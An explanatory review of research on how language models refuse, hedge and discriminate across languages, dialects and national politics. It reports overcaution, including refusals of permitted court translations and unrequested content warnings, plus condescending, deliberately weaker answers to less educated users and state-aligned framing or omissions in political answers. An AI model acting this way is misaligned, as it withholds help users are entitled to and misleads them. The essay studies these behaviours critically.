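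The 169 refusals were only 3.4% of the English sentences, but they were very unevenly spread, and 104 of them concerned race and ethnicity. The study gives "refusal rates" of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". With 50 sentences per group, these figures only make sense as shares of the 169 refusals, or 30, 20 and 15 refusals. On that reading, GPT-5.2 refused about 60% of the English sentences about a Black person and none of the Swahili ones.

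Zhang, Njuguna and Feng conclude that English words, rather than the meaning of the sentences, triggered the refusals. This is plausible, since the model accepted the same content in Swahili. Google Translate made some errors, including an invented word for "Sikh", but these could hardly explain why the model refused nothing in Swahili.

It is less clear that the refusals were mistakes. The natural way to finish a sentence that begins "A Black person tends to" is with a stereotype, although the researchers call the prompts neutral. On race and ethnicity, 39.2% of GPT-5.2's English responses contained a stereotype, compared with 51.2% of its Swahili ones. Part of this difference may come from the refusals, because a refusal contains no stereotype and GPT-5.2 answered every Swahili prompt.

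### Criminal courts and hateful text

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court runs models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Some of its rulings describe sexual and violent crimes in detail. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open-weight models would translate and summarize 100 such passages from public rulings, using German, French, Italian and English versions of each.

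Two of the models refused a noticeable share of the translations, and the share depended on the language they had to write:

| Model | Into German | Into French | Into Italian | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |

The other three, Qwen3, Apertus and Gemma 4, refused almost nothing. But Gemma added content warnings to 41.2% of its translations into English and 20.2% of those into Italian. A count of refusals would miss these warnings, which court staff may see as an attempt to influence their view of a case.

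All four languages have plenty of digital text, so a shortage of it is unlikely to explain the differences. Wuhrmann and colleagues suspect that developers apply safety tuning unevenly across languages. They also found that both models in the table were more likely to refuse when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language of the translation, with odds of refusal about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. Some of the variation was due to chance, since the same request didn't always get the same response.

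A second study of the same court's judgments tested smaller models. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, asked four of them to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs. They then repeated the requests with a sentence in which the user claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. The table shows refusal rates without and with that sentence:

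| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, without | Llama 3.1 8B, with | Apertus 8B, without | Apertus 8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.8% | 69.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| French | 12.5% | 23.4% | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| German | 25.6% | 28.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Stating the user's role, which guides to using AI often recommend, here made two of the models refuse much more often, Llama mainly in English and Apertus mainly in French. The other two, small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, hardly ever refused these paragraphs. Kucherenko and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that these requests were already close to what the models had learned to refuse, and that the mention of a court was enough to make them refuse.

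No ranking of languages by refusal rate holds for all these models. The large Llama refused least in German, while the small one, without the extra sentence, refused most in German. The tasks were different, but a court would still have to test its own model in each of its languages.

Models can also refuse when forum moderators ask them to rewrite a hateful post in neutral words. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) tested this in six languages in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, mostly on models that are now out of date. Outside English, refusals were most common in Spanish, at over 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and least common in Chinese, at 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. These figures include replies that rewrote the post but added a moral lecture.

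This is weaker evidence about language than the court studies, because the posts came from a different collection in each language. The Spanish posts may simply have been nastier. Im and colleagues think the Chinese figure may be low because the models failed to recognise abuse in Chinese.

### Why refusals carry over unevenly

The usual explanation is that developers do most of their safety tuning in English. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in July 2026 that safety training rarely happens in other languages, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 public safety datasets and found that 113 were entirely in English.

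English examples still have some effect in other languages, because models seem to use partly the same internal signal for refusal in every language. A model represents a prompt internally as long lists of numbers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a consistent difference between a model's numbers for harmful and harmless prompts. The more strongly a prompt's numbers show this difference, the more likely the model is to refuse.

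*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that a refusal signal taken from one language also worked in others, but only one of its 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, and tested Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model. The last column below shows how clearly the model's internal numbers separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A score of 1 would mean two distinct groups, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

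| Language | Harmful prompts not refused | After strengthening the English signal | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | Not applicable | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | Not given | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

In Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, the English signal works almost perfectly once it is strong enough, so the model's main problem is probably that harmful prompts don't trigger it often enough. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model barely separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it still failed to refuse more than 40% of the harmful prompts when the signal was strengthened. Refusing seems to require both recognising harm and acting on it, and this model was worse at both in Bashkir and Tajik.

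However, these figures count anything other than a refusal as compliance, so they have the same problem as the Somali ones. A separate measure of successful harmful requests in Belarusian gave 16% rather than 24.7%. Some of the Tajik replies may also have been useless.

English-centred training also doesn't explain why Grok is least safe in English. If its developer trained it to refuse less, using mostly English examples, its refusals may have weakened most in English. This is a guess, and testing it would require details of Grok's training.

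### Refusal training in twelve languages

If a lack of examples is the problem, adding examples in more languages should help. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this with 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost most of their refusals and trained them on pairs of answers to harmful requests, making the refusal in each pair more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

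The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The study counts Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, although Polish is in class 4 of the Joshi scale. Correctness is the average score, from 1 to 5, that an AI grader gave answers to everyday requests in those six languages.

| Languages of the examples | Number of examples | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource | Correctness, low-resource |
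|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 0 | 67.17% | 68.69% | 4.15 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.17% | 9.06% | 3.48 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.59% | 5.18% | 3.55 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.17% | 2.86% | 3.71 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.17% | 0.77% | 3.31 |

Training only on English examples worked quite well in other languages, but not in all of them. The model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% after training in all twelve languages.

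The twelve-language version also had twelve times as many examples, so the mix of languages may not account for all of the improvement. But giving the model six times as many examples in high-resource languages only lowered the low-resource figure from 9.06% to 5.18%. The examples in low-resource languages therefore probably helped.

Correctness scores fell considerably, from 4.15 to 3.31 in the low-resource languages and from 4.04 to 2.58 in Latvian. But English-only training had already lowered the average to 3.48, so most of the loss came with refusal training, whatever the language. The correctness test used only 50 requests per language.

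On Global MMLU, the translated exam, the average score in Polish, Czech and Lithuanian barely fell, from 68.5% to 68.2%. A developer who checked only exam scores could easily miss that the model's written answers had got worse.

Every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, so some of the improvement in safety may have come with more refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't report how often the models refused such requests after training.

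By contrast, the model with 8 billion parameters gave fewer harmful answers in the low-resource languages after English-only training (3.29%) than after training in all twelve languages (5.98%). But when users wrote in the low-resource languages, the English-only version replied in the same language less than half the time.

The team also trained this smaller model on one language at a time. Training on English examples reduced harmful answers in Latvian to 6.2%, slightly lower than the 8.1% from training on Latvian examples. Training on Latvian examples left the rate in English at 35%. Refusals carried over much better from English to Latvian than the reverse, which gives developers some reason to start with English, but not to train only on English.

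### What developers report

Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It reports results with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A company that builds a product on Claude starts without a system prompt, while Anthropic's website supplies one.

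| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Harmless responses, website | Over-refusal, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

The first and third columns give the share of harmful requests that each model refused or answered safely. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 never refused a harmless request in the test but gave more harmful responses than the other three models. Most of the gap between it and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 often declined the request itself but then gave related practical detail. Anthropic says it grades such responses strictly. It ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

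These rates are much better than those of the older open-weight models, although the tests are different. The figures pool all seven languages, so they can't show a refusal gap between languages, and a poor result in one language could go unnoticed.

None of the seven languages is low-resource either. If Neema's clinic used an app built on Fable 5.1, the 0% would be encouraging, but the test didn't include Swahili. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

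Independent tests also leave out most languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, and that public tests for the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, are mostly in English. In joint tests that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led in ten languages, safeguards were consistently weakest against deliberate attempts to get around a model's refusals, especially outside English.

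The Forum says it is still unclear whether safety declines outside English because of the model, developers' separate filters, or both. It advises developers to test the two separately, since retraining a model won't fix a filter that works poorly in Telugu. It cites work by Zhang, Patel and colleagues as evidence of the decline, but doesn't mention their finding that many configurations were least safe in English.

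The same answer may be more dangerous in one country than in another, so translating the same prompts into every language can't determine what a model should refuse. The Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials, where information that is low-risk elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker. Governments also disagree about which political subjects are harmful, and some pressure developers.

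Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. To protect against deliberate attacks, it recommends covering more languages than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak. The brief doesn't say which languages belong in each group or what the minimum level of safety should be.

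## Do models treat non-native and dialect speakers differently?

Some models give worse answers to people who write imperfect English or describe themselves as poorly educated, and many make harsher judgments about people who write in a dialect. So Neema, the nurse in Tanzania, couldn't count on getting the same answer an American nurse would get just by switching from Swahili to English.

A model may answer someone badly because it misunderstands them, or because it understands them but treats them differently. Training on more text in a dialect should reduce misunderstanding, but it may not reduce prejudice.

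### A biography before each question

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now out of date. It used 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions from SciQ and 817 multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA.

The researchers put a short biography of the supposed user before each question. "Dr. Sharon Williams" is a neuroscientist from Boston, and "Jimmy" is a Texan with little schooling. "Dr. Anika Patel" is an astrophysicist from Mumbai, and "Alexei" comes from a Russian village and had little schooling. Patel and Alexei both write imperfect English.

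Claude declined to choose an answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. The rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners, so neither trait had this effect alone. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of the time for every group.

One question was which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat. Claude answered that nuclear bombs do when the prompt included no biography, but it told the less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music.

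To separate education from country, the team also wrote matching biographies that kept the hobbies and other details the same. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
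| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |

Only Claude's results here clearly fit the paper's title. Its score on science questions fell 26 points for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's score barely changed, though with another set of biographies it fell two to three points on SciQ for less educated users from all three countries tested, including the US. Llama 3's score fell 21 points for the highly educated American, so these biographies seem to have lowered its accuracy whoever they described. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 did best for the less educated Iranian.

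Some of Claude's replies suggest that it misread the task as role-play. Asked about investing, it answered as the person in the biography: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." A model playing a villager with little schooling may get science questions wrong as part of the role. Other replies are harder to excuse as role-play. Claude told one user that a question seemed to be outside their life experiences in their small village, although it answered the same question for other users. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated users.

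### Do newer models react to biographies?

The later evidence is more limited and covers traits other than dialect or native language. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. Personas had less effect on how often more capable models refused harmless requests, though some personas still raised refusal rates in some models. The choice of model and task also mattered a lot.

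*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared prompts that state the user's identity with prompts that signal it through dialect. The study asked two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore.

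Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the Black user than the white one, although their biographies differed by only one word. But only 38 of these 1,743 "refusals" cited a policy or flatly declined. The rest were replies such as a request for the full prompt. Such a reply still delays the user, but it is a different problem from a safety rule that blocks Black users.

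Based on Haq and Saldías's counts, refusals seem to depend mostly on the user's biography, although the researchers conclude that writing in dialect sharply reduces them. Gemma gave evasive replies to about 28% of requests when the biography described a Black user, and to an average of 19% when it described a white or Singaporean user. Without a biography, the rate was 5% for requests in African American English, 4% in standard English and under 1% in Singlish, the only dialect with a clearly lower rate.

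Neither study varied English proficiency or education, so the largest effect that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found remains untested on the best current models.

### What real users reveal

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot as Alexei does, and real users mostly reveal their background through their writing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their set-up is unusual and that the biographies they generated are caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

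Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with Chinese users' real requests for help with writing tasks. They had a model translate the requests into English at different levels of fluency. Then 34 open-weight models responded to a sample of 5,000 translated prompts, and another model graded the responses from 1 to 5.

The translations varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), each on a four-point scale. On the scales that mattered, each extra point was associated with a response scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, so the difference between the bottom and top of such a scale would be 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

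The models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes, but they tended to give poorly organised responses to poorly organised requests. This is a problem for people who use a model because they find it hard to write well in English.

The content and mechanics of a request had the largest effects on the quality of the response. A request with poor content gives the model less to work with, so a worse response needn't involve a judgement about the user. Grammar mattered less, and when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of different requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses. A model wrote all the imperfect English, and real learners may make different mistakes.

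Memory features make the stated biographies more realistic, because a chatbot that saves facts about a user and draws on them in later conversations works almost as if a biography came before every question. Suppose Neema mentions in January that she is a nurse in a village and finds English hard. When she asks about morphine in June, those details can affect the answer without her knowing. Her job might make the model more likely to answer, but the saved details might also lead it to give her a simpler or more cautious answer than she needs.

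*The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that stored user profiles changed models' scores on tests of emotional understanding, in ways that favoured privileged users over disadvantaged ones. The questions were about other people in invented situations, so the right answer didn't depend on who was asking.

Memory doesn't reliably improve answers even on average. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the response that used their memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without them in 41.9%. When the researchers told the models to personalise more aggressively, preference for the response without memories rose to 49.3%. Under the ordinary instructions, memory helped GPT and Claude but not Gemini. These figures don't show whether memory worsens answers more for some groups of users than for others.

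### Judging people by their dialect

Models also judge people other than their users, such as job applicants. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise experiment from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects or languages and rate the speakers' character. Instead of recordings, they gave models written text in African American English and standard American English. Some of the text came from 2,019 African American English tweets and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

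The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular adjective. For a set of matched pairs, the strength of the association is

average of log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the first version and 0.2% after the second (made-up figures), the pair scores log 2, or about 0.69. A score of 0 means the dialect makes no difference.

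The study tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now out of date. The older models most strongly associated African American English with words including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three were among the five words that people in studies from 1933 and 1951 most associated with African Americans.

When asked to match writers to jobs, the models linked African American English with cooks, soldiers and guards, and standard English with psychologists, professors and economists. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants found guilty of murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court would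 decide a case this way, so the rates themselves mean little, but the gaps between them come from the defendants' words, because nothing else differed.

### Why training against racism missed this

Asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". Its associations with the dialect were all negative.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to what developers look for. Models learn both open racism and mockery of the dialect from the web. Developers filter out the open racism, and the people who rate answers recognise it and mark it down. But common training sets have no examples that teach a model to treat the same message equally in both dialects, so nothing corrects the association.

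A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI also trained on human ratings, supports this. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while those for the dialect stayed about the same, at −1.15 and −1.03. (OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.)

Later work suggests that this training guards against bias when a race is named but not when a dialect is named. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 rate standard and dialect versions of the same tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models favoured the standard versions, mostly by a small or moderate amount when they saw each tweet alone. The gap generally grew when they saw both versions together, as a program ranking job applicants might. Telling the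 models which dialect each tweet was in made two of the three even more biased in that setting.

These ratings may overstate the prejudice a little. The models rated the tweets rather than their authors, and a tidy rewrite of a casual tweet may seem more articulate whatever the dialect.

### German dialects

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found much the same in German in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They gave ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, Wikipedia passages in seven regional varieties, such as Bavarian and Low German, along with standard German versions. The models then had to choose, for example, which of the two writers should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker.

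A score of 1 means a model always made the stereotypical choice, and 0 means it had no preference. On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, so it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time. Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing a passage written in it, and larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

The task makes the bias look stronger than it would in a real decision. The model had to assign one writer to each job and had no other information about them, so even a slight preference could decide every case. Its choices were also poor guesses, since people who write encyclopedia articles in Bavarian are probably well educated.

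When the researchers scrambled about half the words in the standard passages, the models showed less bias against the scrambled text than against dialect on every trait except friendliness, so they weren't simply reacting to unfamiliar spelling.

### Misunderstanding or prejudice?

In the biography experiment, the question stayed the same for every user, so misunderstanding it can't explain Claude's worse performance. The matched-guise results also point to prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting text in African American English but more prejudiced against its speakers.

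The causes are harder to tell apart when the question itself is in dialect. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compared the Arabic of educated people in Cairo with Sa'idi, a less prestigious Egyptian dialect. Four of the five small models tested gave the Cairo version of a sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. They usually gave the Sa'idi version a higher probability than one with made-up grammar, so they seemed to treat Sa'idi as real Arabic.

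The effect on exam questions was small. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.9 points lower when questions had two or more Sa'idi features than when they had the Cairo equivalents. On one test, one of these models, NileChat, missed 36% of the questions in the Sa'idi version that it had answered correctly in the Cairo version. It missed 33% in the reverse comparison, so most of the change was inconsistency rather than bias against Sa'idi.

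Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tried to rule out misunderstanding in English. A separate program compared the meanings of texts in African American English and standard English and rated them very similar. Yet small open-weight models scored 3.09 points lower on reasoning problems in African American English, a larger drop than with random typos or another language. GPT-5.5 also did worse in the dialect, but each condition had only about 300 problems, so a small gap in one model could be due to chance.

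The program's result doesn't rule out that the tested models understood the problems less well in dialect. They were worse at predicting the dialect text, giving each token a probability about 1.75 times lower on average. Splitting the text into single characters didn't consistently close the accuracy gap, so the tokenizer is probably not the main cause, but weaker comprehension could be.

If prejudice is the problem, developers could train a model to treat a message the same way in dialect and in standard English. Kondapally and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, training it to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap in scores between the two versions shrank for about half of the 12 traits. When it compared them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for the other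 eight.

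## How do national politics shape what models refuse to discuss?

Chinese models refuse political questions about China far more often than American models, and when they do answer, they often repeat the government's position. Chinese law requires much of this. Companies elsewhere also restrict political answers, mostly by choice. Even American models give answers more favorable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese.

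### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) describe the requirements in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

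A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets tests for these duties, and China made it a national standard in 2025. The 2024 version requires developers to write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, some of them about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

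A model that refused everything political would therefore fail, so the developer also has to teach it acceptable answers. The regulator's audits focused on high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment report cited by Pan and Xu.

### What travels with the weights

A developer can comply by removing forbidden material from the training text, tuning the model to refuse or to give approved answers, or adding a filter to its hosted service. According to the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, for example, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the company 360 improved its program for recognising and blocking sensitive content. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, some questions trigger a message suggesting a change of topic, after which the conversation disappears from the user's history.

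Data selection and tuning affect the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets their effects. A filter runs on the provider's servers, so it doesn't affect people who run the weights themselves.

Most researchers question models through the developer's service, so they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or the filter. The wording can be a clue, though. An error message or the same reply to many different questions probably comes from a filter, while a refusal whose wording varies probably comes from the model.

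### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions, each up to 100 times. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. All the models are now out of date, and all but DeepSeek and GPT-4o predate 2025.

Baichuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, on whom the government publishes a lot of material.

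DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate responses about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some of these errors may come from gaps in the models' knowledge, since the study has no way to separate deliberate falsehoods from guesses.

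The third measure, length, is less convincing. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, partly because refusals are short. In Pan and Xu's supporting data, DeepSeek's and ChatGLM's answers were about as long as GPT-4's or longer once refusals were removed.

Weaker technology can't explain most of the Chinese models' higher refusal rate, because the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects such as China's charity law. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which might explain the difference, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown causation.

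### The same request in different countries

A better test is to keep the request the same and change only the place. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
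|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted to do. The Chinese models refused 32.6% of requests to express an opinion and 59.7% of requests to organise other people. Even when the organising was meant to support the government, they refused 53.7% of requests. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors removed calls for collective action more consistently than criticism. But the models were less selective than that research would predict, since they also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government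 without organising anyone.

The American models refused nearly a quarter of the requests set in China, so refusals about Chinese politics aren't unique to Chinese models. Refusing may have been a way to protect the user, who could be arrested for organising a petition in China, but the study doesn't test this.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of overall refusal rates because the researchers compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones. The gap in refusal rates between the Chinese models and the others was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests, which suggests that the Chinese models' extra refusals were concentrated in politics. With only eight models, however, a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

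### Answers that a refusal count misses

A model can also withhold information without refusing to answer. It can repeat an official position as fact, or give an accurate answer that leaves out the important part. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the system that blocks foreign websites. A count of refusals would not include this answer.

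*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how misleading such a count can be. Human reviewers read the answers four small open-weight models gave to 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. An answer could fall into more than one category.

| Model | Developer | Refused | Accurate | Official framing | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 0% | 3% | 94% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 78% | 41% |
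| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 12% | 88% | 0% | 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 0% | 34% | 9% | 59% |

GLM gave by far the most accurate answers of the four models, but refusals alone would make it look like the most restricted and Qwen look completely open.

Frank also compared successive Qwen models on 16 questions in Chinese. An AI grader scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure party talking points):

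| Model | Released | Refused | Average score of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

On matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, all the models scored about 1. The newest Qwen models no longer refused to answer, but their answers fully followed the official line. One would expect this from a developer that has to keep its model's refusals within a limit, though the study does not show that the limit was the reason.

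The scores are rough because the test has only sixteen questions, so a single refusal changes the rate by about six percentage points. In a related test, the AI grader labelled 43 answers as evasive in the party's favour, but a human reviewer agreed on only 14 of them. The human reviews of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek are therefore better evidence than the exact scores.

When Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers deflected the request without refusing it, for example by recommending official channels. In English, 2% did.

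Models outside China can also restrict a subject without refusing to discuss it. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models rarely refused questions about restricted books. Instead, they added warnings and hedges, and the amount depended on the kind of book and how the question was phrased.

### Omissions about political figures

Leaving facts out is the hardest of these behaviours to measure, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) based that decision on the models' own answers. They used answers to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. The answers came from 14 models from 2024, made in the United States, China, Russia,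 France and Israel.

A model made an omission if, for example, it didn't mention a crime that at least 80% of the models said a person had committed. GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of the relevant figures from one group of developed countries. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted information about them, so counting only refusals would have missed most of what it withheld.

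The method has weaknesses. Most of the models are Western, so a Chinese or Russian model that disagrees with them can appear to be withholding information. Only 9 of the 57 figures born in China had a crime that enough models agreed on. Short answers also omit more of everything, and Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude, which had some of the highest omission rates, all wrote short answers.

### Is language or origin the better predictor?

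The developer's country seems to affect refusals more than the language of the question does. Pan and Xu found that models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger.

Chinese models agree with official talking points much more often in Chinese than in English. The main figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that ran the DeepSeek weights on its own computers, so DeepSeek's filter couldn't have affected the results. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. American models did so in 2% to 3%. On a later, larger set of questions, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points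 in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

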